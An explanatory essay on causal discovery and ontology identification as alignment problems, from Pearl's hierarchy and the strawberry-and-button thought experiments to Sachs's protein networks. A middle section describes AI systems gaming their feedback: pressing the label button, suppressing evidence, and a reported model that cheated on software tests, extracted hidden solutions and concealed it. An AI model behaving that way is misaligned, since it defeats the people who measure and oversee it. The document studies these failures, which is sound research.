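# Learning causal networks from sensory data: the problem of a human-understandable world model for AI alignment

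## Causal networks, prediction and sensory data

Learning a causal network from sensory data means working out, from raw observations such as the pixels of a video, what things are in the scene and which of them affect which. Researchers have studied how to find causal relations for decades, mostly with variables that a person had already chosen and measured. Work on identifying the things themselves is newer, and nobody has a general method for it. The problem matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, because some alignment plans depend on an AI whose world model contains the things people care about in a form that people can find and check.

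A causal network is a set of variables joined by arrows that run from causes to effects, together with a rule for how each variable depends on its direct causes. For example, rain and a hose can both wet the ground, so one arrow runs from "rain" to "wet ground" and another from "hose" to "wet ground". The direction of the arrows matters because, as Lange and Kording (2025) point out in *Causality in the human niche*, soaking the ground with a hose produces no rain clouds.

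If a gardener gets out the hose in dry spells, rain and hose use correlate negatively although neither affects the other, because a dry spell makes rain rare and hose use common. The dry spell is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate. If nobody records dry spells and a model infers them from everything else, "dry spell" is also a latent variable, meaning one that is inferred and not directly observed. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. A visitor who turns on the tap without regard to the weather performs an intervention, written do(hose = on). Someone who sees the hose running should expect no rain today, but the visitor learns nothing about rain from having turned it on.

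The usual formal version is the structural causal model. In the notation of Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, each variable gets an equation

X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i),

where PA_i stands for the direct causes of X_i and U_i for influences from outside the model, which count as noise. An intervention replaces one of the functions f_i with a constant and leaves the other equations alone. X has a causal effect on Y if setting X to some value x gives Y a different distribution from setting X to some other value x′. A predictive model is a looser thing. It gives the probability of further observations from those already made, and it needs no arrows to do so.

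### Same data, different networks

Suppose two variables, X and Y, are each 1 half of the time and 0 the other half, and agree 80% of the time. Then both are 1 in 40% of the records, both are 0 in 40%, and each of the two mismatched combinations occurs in 10%.

These records could come from the network "X causes Y", in which a fair coin sets X, and Y copies X with probability 0.8 and takes the opposite value otherwise. "Y causes X", with the roles exchanged, produces the same records. A hidden fair coin also produces them if X and Y each copy it independently with probability about 0.887. A predictor that has learned the frequencies perfectly will give the same answers whichever network is the real one. The networks differ in their predictions only when someone intervenes to set X.

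| Network | Chance that Y = 1 after seeing X = 1 | Chance that Y = 1 after do(X = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Y causes X | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A hidden coin causes both | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In the second and third networks the intervention cuts the arrow into X, and Y carries on as the coin toss it always was. A million more passive records would pin down the 0.8 in the middle column to more decimal places and do nothing for the right-hand column. A hundred trials of setting X to 1 would do a great deal, since they would yield about 80 cases of Y = 1 or about 50. (To separate the second network from the third, someone would have to set Y as well.)

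The same ambiguity arises in larger networks whenever two of them imply the same pattern of statistical independence, a relation called Markov equivalence. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate the practical consequences with toy data on two genes that correlate equally strongly with a trait. Gene A causes the trait, while gene B only shares a cause with it. Knocking out gene A weakens the trait and knocking out gene B doesn't affect it, but this difference can't be predicted from the two correlations.

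### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

The gap between the two columns is one case of a general division. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causal networks, sorts questions into three levels. The lowest is seeing, as in "What does a symptom tell me about a disease?" This is written P(y | x), the probability of y given that one observes x. The next is doing, as in "If I take aspirin, will my headache go away?" This is written P(y | do(x)). The highest is imagining otherwise, as in "My headache went away after I took aspirin, but would it have gone away anyway?" These counterfactual questions ask about an alternative to something that already happened.

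*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes an invented drug for which the levels of the hierarchy give different answers. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to the disease. Of these, 95% have hypertension, which none of the other patients have, and doctors usually prescribe the drug to patients with hypertension. Among treated patients, the resistant ones survive and the others die. Without treatment, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

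In the records, 74% of the people who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not, because doctors mostly gave it to the people it helps. This makes the drug look effective, but only 25% of people would survive if a health official gave it to everybody, compared with 40% if the official withheld it from everybody. At the third level, one can ask how many of the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived had they taken it. The answer is only about 2%.

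Experiments do not settle questions at the third level either. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two causal models under which a randomised trial finds 50% survival with a treatment and 50% without. In one model the treatment does nothing. In the other, half of the patients survive only if treated and the other half only if untreated. If a treated patient died, the first model implies that the patient would have died anyway, and the second implies that the treatment was fatal. No trial can distinguish the two models, because nobody can put the same patient through both arms.

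Bareinboim and colleagues proved that these examples are typical. According to their Causal Hierarchy Theorem, for almost every causal model, data from a lower level leave some questions at a higher level unanswered. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions in going from passive observation to interventions, since for every structural causal model, another model generates the same passive data but implies a different answer to some question about interventions. The proof assumes little beyond finitely many variables with finitely many values and no causal loops.

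The theorem covers only some questions, and it is about kinds of data. In 2018 Pearl drew the broader conclusion that the learning machines of the day were confined to the lowest level, whatever objective they optimised. That seems right for a system that only fits passive records of its surroundings. It is much less clearly right for a robot that tries things out, or for a language model, since (as Lange and Kording note) large bodies of text contain causal descriptions written by people.

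### What can bridge the levels

Getting from seeing to doing takes something besides more passive data. One option is a causal diagram that the investigator already has reason to trust. If the diagram implies that adjusting for some measured variable Z removes all the confounding between X and Y, then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

The formula averages the effect of X across the groups defined by Z, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. In the drug example, hypertension can serve as Z because resistance influences the prescription only through it. All treated patients with hypertension survive, as do about 1.6% of treated patients without it. Hypertension occurs in 23.75% of the population, so the formula gives 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164, or 0.25. This equals the survival rate under compulsory treatment, although the calculation uses only the misleading records.

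But the estimate depends on the diagram being correct. Pearl observes that in the simplest case, with one measured common cause and one effect under study, the diagram has no testable implications, so no data could confirm or refute it. An investigator who draws the wrong arrows will get a precise number with no warning of the mistake. Pearl's framework includes useful procedures for detecting when a given set of assumptions is too weak to answer a question, but they don't test whether the assumptions are true.

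Weaker assumptions can also help identify the causal network. Many methods assume faithfulness, which means that any independence in the data comes from the arrows rather than a numerical coincidence. Others restrict the equations, for instance by requiring that noise adds to the effect or that each variable has few causes. Time order also helps, but only partly. If X always comes before Y in the two-variable example, we can rule out "Y causes X" but not the hidden coin.

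Lange and Kording argue that an agent able to intervene easily can often skip the hard problem, because predicting the outcomes of its own interventions is close to an ordinary learning task. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) adds a condition. A model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action has learned the action's effect only if the actions were random, or if nothing outside the modelled state influenced both the action and the outcome. Suppose a robot learns from the logs of a human operator who pushed a block only when it looked stable, and the robot's state description leaves out stability. The robot will then overestimate how safe pushing is.

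### Three tasks

The discussion so far has taken variables such as rain, hypertension or X as given, but a camera supplies only pixels. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) note that most work on causality starts with the causal variables already known, and they call discovering such variables from low-level observations a central problem. Learning a human-understandable causal network from sensory data therefore involves three tasks: finding the variables in the data, finding the arrows between them, and making both understandable to people.

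Kori and Russo give the example of a robot looking at a table with a red block, a blue block and a goal region. To find the variables, the robot has to turn its images into a list of entities, each with properties such as position, colour and velocity, and then a list of relations, such as the red block leaning on the blue one. The arrows of a causal network have nothing to connect until this is done. Passive images are not enough in general to learn such variables. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) state in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* that learning high-level causal variables and a causal model from pixels is impossible from observational data alone. They prove that it becomes possible, under mild assumptions, with paired samples from before and after random interventions.

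Other research examines when a small set of summary variables can stand in for many measurements. Usually an expert proposes the high-level model and then tests whether the low-level system fits it. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the high-level model directly from the measurements. They show that this can work when the low-level network has a simple structure, in which its matrix of connections has low rank.

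Finding the arrows is hard even with perfect variables, both because of the ambiguities above and because the number of candidate networks grows so quickly with the number of variables. There are 25 ways to join three variables by arrows without forming a loop, 543 ways for four, and about 4 × 10^18 for ten.

Success at both would still not guarantee that a person could understand the result. Lange and Kording give two causal accounts of a broken vase. In one, kinetic energy turns into local stress and cracks spread through a network of molecules. In the other, the cat knocks the vase off the shelf. Both are true, but most people can use only the second. A subtler difficulty lies in what theorists count as recovering a model. Kori and Russo treat two models as equivalent if they differ only in which slot stores the red block and which stores the blue one, since their predictions and decisions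 are the same. That is reasonable for their purposes, but a person who wants to know which slot holds the red block needs a label that the mathematics does not provide.

Some alignment plans need all three tasks. To protect something people value, an AI needs a model with a variable for that thing and the arrows that determine how its own actions would affect it. People also need some way to confirm that the variable is the one they meant. Hobbhahn and Seiler, in *Causality, Transformative AI and alignment*, add that a slightly wrong causal model will give wrong predictions outside its training conditions, where mistakes may be hardest to catch.

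### An objection to the framework

Lange and Kording doubt that structural causal models suit an agent acting in the everyday world. Such models assume that the variables have been chosen in advance, that the causal arrows don't change, and usually that there are no unobserved confounders. Many everyday situations are hard to fit to these assumptions. When two billiard balls collide, whether ball A launches ball B or ball B stops ball A depends on the observer's frame of reference. In a ring of dominoes, each piece can topple either neighbour, so the direction of the arrows depends on which domino somebody pushes and which way. A person who finds an unfamiliar push button in a dark room will guess that it works like a light switch, whereas a common assumption in this framework is that knowing one mechanism gives no information about another.

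Some of this has a technical answer. One can describe the billiard balls accurately by giving each ball a separate position and velocity at every moment, with arrows running forward in time, though Lange and Kording fairly call this cumbersome. Extensions of the framework also allow loops. Lange and Kording grant that the framework is very useful where its assumptions roughly hold, as they often do in medicine and economics. More importantly, they define a causal model as any model that treats acting differently from observing, so the two-variable example would still apply under a different formalism. Rival formalisms also need assumptions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, compare three frameworks and start from the premise that causal conclusions require assumptions beyond those of purely statistical analysis.

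The part of the objection about the goal seems hardest to dismiss. Lange and Kording want researchers to worry less about guarantees of recovering the true model and more about finding models that are good enough for the agent's tasks. This is probably good advice for building a capable agent. It is less reassuring for alignment, because a model can be good enough for those tasks while blurring or omitting the thing people wanted the agent to look after.

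## The strawberry and the webcam: why alignment plans need the causes behind the pixels

A strawberry in front of a webcam gives perhaps the simplest example of an AI pursuing the wrong goal. In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a teacher who wants an AI to do a task involving strawberries, so the teacher shows it various objects and tells it which ones are strawberries. (Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a nonprofit that was among the first to work on alignment.) The AI receives only the webcam's pixels. The teacher uses "strawberry" to mean an object that causes those pixels, but the AI might learn that it means a certain arrangement of pixels. A photograph of a strawberry in front of the lens would then satisfy its goal.

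While the AI only watches, both goals fit the examples, because every positive example contains both a strawberry and a strawberry-like image. More examples of the same kind can't separate the two goals, just as more passive records couldn't separate the three networks behind X and Y. The difference matters once the AI can act on its own camera.

Yudkowsky proposed a toy version of the problem, which he still considered pretty difficult. Somebody would have to exhibit an algorithm that

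- (a) has a causal model of its environment;
- (b) can learn concepts at any level of that model, including the level of sense data;
- (c) can learn a goal concept and pursue it;
- (d) has the means to feed its own senses false data or to make fake objects;
- (e) pursues the goal about the cause of the data all the same, even when it could have fooled itself.

Without condition (d), the test could not show which goal the system has, because a system that cannot cheat behaves the same under either one. Condition (a) depends on causal learning, because the goal must be defined in terms of a variable.

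### The person at the button

Arbital, a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote many entries, extends the example in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. One person places objects on a pedestal, and another presses a button when they see a strawberry there. The label therefore comes at the end of a causal chain that runs from a strawberry farm to the strawberry, the pedestal, the second person's eyes and judgement, and the button. The two people want the AI to pick out the strawberry, but concepts from later in the chain predict the labels better because they reflect everything that happened earlier, including any mistakes.

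Suppose a plastic strawberry fools the person at the button in ten of 1,000 training cases. In one other case, she accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry.

| Concept the AI might learn | Labels it predicts correctly |
|---|---|
| There is a strawberry on the pedestal | 989 of 1,000 |
| The person believes there is a strawberry on the pedestal | 999 of 1,000 |
| Something presses the button | 1,000 of 1,000 |

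An algorithm that selected only for accuracy would choose the button. Many learning methods also favour simple concepts, which helps at first. Specifying which 11 of 1,000 cases are exceptions takes about 84 bits, and describing a human mind takes vastly more, so a system with no model of people does best with "strawberry" and a short list of errors. A system that already models the person and the button for other reasons can refer to them with very few extra bits, so the button is then likely to be the simpler option. Arbital describes a similar risk, in which the problem may appear only once the AI is capable enough to model the person at the button, after everything has looked fine in development.

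Experiments make things worse here, although they helped so much with X and Y. If the AI pressed the button itself with nothing on the pedestal, it would get a positive label, which would confirm the button hypothesis. That hypothesis is true as a claim about what causes the labels, so an AI can have an entirely correct causal model of its situation and still aim at the wrong variable.

Arbital's *Environmental goals* states the problem formally, using an apricot on a plate as the goal. Variables E_1, …, E_n describe the environment, and E_1 = 1 means the apricot is on the plate. The agent receives a camera image S and a reward R, and produces an action A. In training, the designers keep A within a narrow range, so that only the first few environmental variables change and R always equals E_1. Later the range widens, and some of the other variables can take non-zero values, which produce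 reward without an apricot and with less effort. One would expect an agent trained on R in the usual way to make apricots at first and then switch to these easier sources of reward.

In a solution, the agent would have to keep pursuing E_1 and use its wider range of actions to do so more effectively, which rules out switching off its learning after the first phase. At some point the agent must also be able to interfere with the camera. Otherwise it might pass the test by optimising some feature of S that happens to track the apricot perfectly.

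The entry considers two approaches. One is to identify E_1 as a latent cause while the agent is still passive, and attach the goal to it. The other is to train the agent not to tamper. Designers would repeatedly give it new ways to cheat, flag the resulting rewards as fake for the first several rounds, then stop flagging them and see whether the agent still avoids cheating. Yudkowsky says the second approach is closer to something one could try with existing tools, but it may only teach the agent not to interfere itself. He would have more hope for an agent whose goal was about the apricot if a stranger started meddling with the reward button.

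### The pointers problem

All of this assumes that the AI's model represents strawberries or apricots. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) asks what happens if the AI and the person divide up the world differently.

Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replaces the person with an idealised agent. Its world model is a causal network over variables X, and a utility function u(X) scores how good each state of those variables is. The agent takes whichever action A gives the highest value of

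E[u(X) | do(A)],

which is the average utility that its own model predicts if it takes action A. Few of the variables in X are observations. People think in terms of trees, cars and other people, all of which they infer from light and sound, so their utility depends mostly on latent variables. Their sense data do not generally settle what those variables are, since even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video.

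Wentworth adds that the agent computes parts of its model only when it needs them, so it can value the happiness of someone it will never meet or think about. It also cares about the real state of things, not its own estimate of them. For example, someone whose friend went missing ten years ago wants the friend to be happy, whether or not they ever hear any news.

A latent variable belongs to a model, and the model may be wrong. For example, a person can want ghosts to actually be happy, even though ghosts don't exist. The pointers problem is to specify which functions of which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a given agent's model. This includes defining "correspond" precisely enough that the result can be given to an AI as an objective.

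Wentworth's main example is an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In some of these worlds a mass killing is taking place in an obscure country.

| World | What the pictures show | The person's ranking | The ranking if the person knew everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| No killing | Ordinary life | High | High |
| Killing that the news reports | Ordinary life, and mass graves on the news | Low | Low |
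| Killing that nobody reports | Ordinary life | High | Low |

"No mass graves on the news" fits all three of the person's answers, whereas "no mass killings" gets the last one wrong. An AI that learned from these answers would suppress the news if that were easier than preventing the killing. It would be maximising the person's estimate of u by choosing the evidence they base it on.

Wentworth points out that having a person rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures works only if the person can think through all the consequences, has an accurate model to do it with, and can fit the actions into that model. A premodern farmer couldn't have ranked proposals for genetic engineering. Watching how people behave doesn't solve the problem either, because their choices depend on estimates, and we can't learn from those choices how much they value the happiness of people the choices never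 affect.

An AI that plans with the person's model inherits the person's errors and may predict badly, but if it plans with its own, better model, that model may not contain the variables the person cares about.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a MIRI report, gives an example of how the second possibility could happen. Programmers train a system to produce diamond, and label each outcome with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The system then replaces its atomic physics with a nuclear model, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons instead of atoms. It might now find no carbon in any outcome it considers likely, and be indifferent between all of them. Its behavior would then depend on the tiny probability it still gave to worlds where atoms are fundamental. A chemist could tell it that a nucleus with six protons is carbon, but it is hard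 to find a general method by which the system would work this out for itself.

The dilemma is worse for some concepts than for others. Carbon has an exact counterpart in the better theory, and Wentworth thinks that "tree" has a good one too. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and learning about one helps to predict others, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern. In later work on "natural latents", he looks for conditions under which two models must share a variable. Ghosts have no counterpart. Much of what people value, such as friendship or fairness, probably lies in between. People also don't have a single tidy causal network or a consistent utility function, which makes the problem harder.

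### The order of steps in a full plan

Few people have tried to write out a complete plan in which an AI goes from a model of the world to human values. June Ku did so in MetaEthical.AI, a project that consists largely of program code. Ku (2019), in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, supposes that computing power is unlimited and that the AI starts with a full causal model, down to the lowest physical level, of both the world and every adult's brain. Her outline in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* fills in what happens next. In order, the steps are:

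1. *Obtain the causal models.* The world and each brain come as causal models in Pearl's sense. The plan takes these as given.
2. *Find each brain's decision algorithm.* This step starts from the brain's causal model and looks for an algorithm that mirrors it, so that following the brain's physical states and following the algorithm lead to the same decision. Among the candidates, it favours algorithms that compress the brain's behaviour well and that make the person come out as coherent and rational.
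3. *Work out what the algorithm's symbols mean.* The symbols come from step 2. Those for sense data refer to their own occurrence. Others refer to logical and causal combinations of these, such as "the cause of these sensations".
4. *Work out what the person would value on reflection.* Besides ordinary preferences, the algorithm from step 2 includes the person's standards for deciding what to value. The AI simulates many ways in which the person might develop, and gives more weight to those that meet the standards better without turning the person into somebody else.
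5. *Translate the values into facts about the world.* The values from step 4 are still in the brain's own terms. The meanings from step 3 tie them to events in the world model from step 1.
6. *Combine everyone's values.* A social welfare function, meaning a rule for aggregating preferences, takes the translated values and returns the AI's goal.

Step 3 is Ku's answer to the strawberry problem. In the discussion of her *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* (2021), she suggests that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states. A brain's states refer to outside causes when interpreting them that way better explains how the brain works and behaves, for instance because the brain reasons according to the rules of Pearl's causal models.

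One reader asked for whom the explanation would be better. A being that could track every particle in a brain would not need to mention beliefs or desires, and might not categorize things as people do. In reply to a similar worry, Ku said that physical states really are beliefs or desires if they play the right role. But deciding which role is right requires some standard, and Ku chose compression and coherence.

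Every later step depends on step 1, the only step the plan doesn't explain how to carry out. When asked, Ku said she was assuming the world's basic categories were given, perhaps by an oracle or by a model the AI had inferred. Her plan doesn't need a world model that people can understand, because it takes their concepts directly from their brains. But without such a model, people would have little chance of checking the result. Even the code is difficult to check. Ku reported automated tests for about 42% of its procedures, mostly the easier ones, and noted that software for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one.

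MIRI's early research agenda starts with an AI that has only sense data. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask how such a system could build a world model with several levels of description. It would then need ontology identification, which means finding the things in that model that a goal refers to. After that, the system could learn from labelled examples which outcomes are good, notice where the examples are ambiguous, and ask its operators about them. It would also need a model of the operators, since people care much more about whether a smiling figure is a real human than about whether there is a breeze.

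If the labels apply to states of the world model, they may become useless when the model changes, as with the diamonds. If they apply to observations, the system has to work out which objects they refer to. Soares suggested that the procedure that infers causes from sense data might also infer what somebody has labelled, and repeat this each time the model improves. He found this promising but thought it needed new ideas before anyone could formalise it. He also suspected that the several levels would matter, since people rarely think about their surroundings in terms of atoms. Ku's plan has a single complete low-level model and leaves all the higher-level concepts to the brains.

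Both plans put a causal model of the world before anything about values, but that doesn't mean researchers should solve the problems in that order. A commenter on a forum post called *A sketch of a value learning sovereign* doubted that ontology identification was a good place to begin. The commenter thought it was harder to infer a person's goals at all, and that any method for doing that would probably also deal with ontology identification, while solving ontology identification would do little for goal inference. The reader who questioned Ku's standards also asked whether an AI could work out people's values and locate them in its world model at the same time.

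These seem like good reasons not to insist that causal learning be solved before all other research. But the AI's model still has to contain a thing in the world by the time anyone directs a goal at it. According to Arbital's *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, nobody had a realistic scheme for identifying any goal in a model rich enough to describe the physical universe. The entry allows one exception, in which people inspect the AI's model once it is advanced enough and write the goal in its terms by hand, which is possible only if they can read the model.

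### Do language models make the step unnecessary?

Most of this work predates modern chatbots. As Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) recounts, leading AI researchers were still debating in 2019 whether an AI could ever understand human values. Many prominent systems of the time learned by trial and error in simulated environments, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing millions of games of Go against itself. Language models instead learn from huge amounts of human writing, and they handle words such as "strawberry" and "harmless" very well without anyone having to give them a causal network with a variable for each.

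Some researchers conclude that much of the old problem has gone away. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he had left his AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He says models now understand human values "fairly innately". In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

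There is also evidence about behaviour. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, describes how the company uses one model to try to provoke another into misbehaving and a third to judge the transcript. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal in the second half of 2025, and a modest amount of extra training reduced one serious kind of misbehaviour to essentially zero. His colleague Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), also considers most current language models pretty well aligned. Both work for a company that sells such models, and Leike calls the measure very imperfect, though the best available.

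The usual reply is that knowing what people want is different from wanting it. Soares and Fallenstein gave the example of contraception: people have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and this hasn't made them find contraceptives abhorrent. Soares used human evolution as an example again in 2025, when the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked him why helpful chatbots shouldn't give people hope. In the same way, an AI could explain exactly how a plastic strawberry differs from a real one even though its training had directed it at the button. The argument does not show that this will happen, let alone that it will be fatal. Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book, as quoted in the forum essay *IABIED Book Review*, claims that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone, but that conclusion needs many further premises.

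A commenter on the forum post *The dissolution of AI safety* rejects the distinction for language models, arguing that they have no lasting hidden state in which they could decide that dogs aren't cute while writing that they are. This may be fair for a single short answer, but it is less convincing for a model that writes out long chains of reasoning, reads them back and acts on them for hours.

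A recent case suggests that the gap between concept and goal is real. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reported that on METR's standard setup for software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model it had tested. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the test software, extracted solutions it wasn't meant to see, and then tried to hide what it had done. In documentation quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges instances of the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

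The cheating made the model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Other ways of treating the cheating can raise the estimate above 270 hours.

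In this case the test score corresponds to the button and working software to the strawberry. If The Decoder's description is right, the attempts at concealment suggest that the model had some grasp of what its testers would object to. It would then have had the concept without the goal. But training that rewarded passing tests could also produce a habit of exploiting them, without any stable goal. The case gives little support to the idea that a better world model would have helped, because the model could probably already have described the intended result, and its training had failed to make it pursue that result.

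Leike says that alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what models produce. In the strawberry example, feedback works as long as the person at the button can tell real fruit from plastic. Once models act in ways that people can't follow, many current techniques stop working as they do now, a problem he considers unsolved.

So language models have made it much easier to get human concepts into an AI, which weakens the case for solving causal learning first. But they don't yet provide a way to give an AI a goal about the thing itself, rather than its appearance in the sensory data, when nobody can check the labels. Leike hopes people won't have to find one alone. They could build an AI about as good as they are at alignment research, check its work while they still understand it, and let it work out how to align superhuman AI. The research AI would then have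 to solve Yudkowsky's problem or find a plan that avoids it.

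## Protein signalling in cells: finding the network when the variables are measured

An AI that has to find strawberries in its sensory data must learn both what the variables are and how they affect one another. The second task is easier to study alone, using variables that somebody has already chosen and measured. Researchers call it causal discovery, and the best-known attempt on real data comes from cell biology. In *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data*, Sachs, Perez and colleagues (2005) measured 11 molecules in thousands of human immune cells and used a computer to infer which molecules affect which.

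They also treated some of the cells with chemicals that act as interventions. What this added depends on how much one can learn without experiments, which is sometimes more than the example of X and Y suggests.

### Finding arrows without experiments

The PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published in 1991 and which takes its name from their first names, relies on tests of whether variables are independent. Suppose someone records each day whether it rained, whether a sprinkler ran, whether the ground was wet and whether anybody slipped. The sprinkler is on a timer that ignores the weather. Rain falls on half of the days, and the sprinkler runs on half. The ground is wet on 90% of days with rain, the sprinkler or both, and on 10% of other days. People slip more often when it is wet. The algorithm receives the daily records and none of this background, and proceeds as follows:

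1. Draw a link, without an arrowhead, between every pair of variables. This gives six links.
2. Remove the link between any two variables that are independent. Rain and the sprinkler are, so their link goes. The other five stay, including the one between rain and slipping, because rainy days have more slips.
3. Test the remaining pairs again while holding a neighbouring variable fixed. Among days with wet ground, slips are equally common with and without rain, and the same is true among days with dry ground. The link between rain and slipping therefore goes, and so does the link between the sprinkler and slipping. Holding two variables fixed removes nothing more. Three links are left, and all of them meet at "wet".
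4. Look for collisions. Rain and the sprinkler have no link to each other, but both have a link to "wet". If "wet" caused both of them, or lay on a path from one to the other, they would have been correlated in step 2. They were independent, so both arrows must point into "wet".
5. Work out the directions that are left. If slipping caused wet ground, its arrow would collide with rain's arrow at "wet", and rain and slipping would have been independent in step 2. They were not, so the arrow runs from "wet" to slipping.

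Of the 543 possible loop-free networks on four variables, only the correct one remains, and nobody had to touch the sprinkler.

The collision in step 4 makes this possible. It also shows up in the data in a second way, since two independent causes become correlated when we look only at cases where their effect occurred. On wet days, the chance of rain is 50% if the sprinkler ran and 90% if it didn't, because without the sprinkler, something else probably wetted the ground.

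### What stays undetermined

Without the sprinkler, the method finds much less. Rain and slipping are correlated, but become independent once "wet" is held fixed. We would expect this if rain caused wet ground and wet ground caused slips, but also if slips caused wet ground and wet ground caused rain, or if wet ground caused both.

These three networks are therefore Markov equivalent. Two loop-free networks are equivalent when they have the same links and the same collisions between variables that have no link to each other. The PC algorithm can at best find the equivalence class, the set of all networks equivalent to the true one. It draws an arrowhead on each link where every member of the class agrees on the direction, and leaves the other links without one. If 11 variables are all linked to one another, there are no independences to use, and the class has roughly 40 million members, one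 for each ordering of the variables.

Soaking the ground with a hose is enough to distinguish the three networks for rain. The first predicts more slips and no change in rain, the second predicts more rain and no change in slips, and the third predicts a change in both.

### Three assumptions and how they fail

The algorithm's success in the sprinkler example depends on three assumptions. One is the causal Markov condition, which requires that once a variable's direct causes are held fixed, the variable is independent of everything except its own effects. This can fail because of how people collect the data. For example, an insurer might hear only about days when someone slipped. In its records, rain and the sprinkler would be negatively correlated even though neither affects the other and they have no common cause, so the algorithm would keep a false link between them.

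The second assumption, faithfulness, fails when effects cancel. Suppose a controller replaces the timer and runs the sprinkler on exactly the days without rain. The ground is then wet on 90% of days whatever the weather. Wetness is independent of rain and of the sprinkler, so the algorithm removes both links and concludes that neither rain nor the sprinkler wets the ground. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, note that faithfulness is untestable, but that exact cancellation is unlikely if the strengths of the arrows are drawn independently at random. That is less reassuring for systems that act to keep some quantity steady, such as a house with a thermostat or a living cell.

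The third assumption is that there are no hidden confounders. If the gardener runs the sprinkler in dry spells that nobody records, the algorithm keeps a false link between rain and the sprinkler. It also loses the collision, since step 4 only applies to pairs without a link. With this one variable missing, the output is four links with no arrowheads, so the algorithm loses every direction it had got right.

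### The signalling network

When a T cell (a kind of immune cell) detects a signal at its surface, molecules inside it activate one another in a cascade, often by attaching phosphate groups. Sachs and colleagues used antibodies that bind to 11 of these molecules, mostly in a particular phosphorylated form. An instrument called a flow cytometer then measured the levels of all 11 in each cell.

The cells came from nine experimental conditions. In two, the researchers gave only a general stimulus to switch the cascade on. In each of the other seven, they used a chemical that activates or inhibits a specific molecule, such as a drug that blocks the protein Mek. The full analysis used 5,400 data points, each from one cell.

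The researchers searched for the network with the best score instead of using the PC algorithm. The computer changed one arrow at a time, and the score rose with fit to the data and fell with complexity. The researchers then averaged 500 high-scoring networks and kept the arrows that appeared in at least 85% of them, a cutoff that *Identifying significant edges in graphical models of molecular networks* calls arbitrary. As in the sprinkler example, the method leaves out an arrow between two variables when other arrows already explain their correlation. The proteins Raf and Erk correlate, for instance, but the network has no arrow between them because Raf affects Erk through Mek.

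Sachs and colleagues compared the result with the biological literature.

| Outcome | Number of arrows |
|---|---|
| Well established, found in the right direction | 14 |
| Well established, found in reverse | 1 |
| Less well known, but in at least one earlier paper | 2 |
| Well established, missed | 3 |

The researchers suspect that the three missed arrows belong to feedback loops, which their method could not represent.

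One of the less well-known arrows ran from Erk to another protein, Akt. None of the nine conditions had acted on Erk directly, so this arrow predicted the result of an experiment that was not in the data. The researchers then suppressed one form of Erk, Erk1, in new cells. As the network predicted, Akt activity fell and the activity of a third protein, PKA, did not change significantly. Suppressing the other form, Erk2, did not affect Akt. This is only one test, but it seems more convincing than agreement with the literature because it checks a prediction about an intervention, which is what causal networks are used for.

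To see how much the interventions had helped, the team repeated the analysis on 1,200 cells without them. The new network had ten links, none with a direction. Eight matched known connections, and ten known connections were missing. The smaller sample may explain some of the missing links, because cutting the full data to 420 cells also made the result much worse. The loss of every direction is stronger evidence that the interventions had helped. The data from the 1,200 cells apparently contained no collisions clear enough to reveal the direction of a link, as the one in the sprinkler example did.

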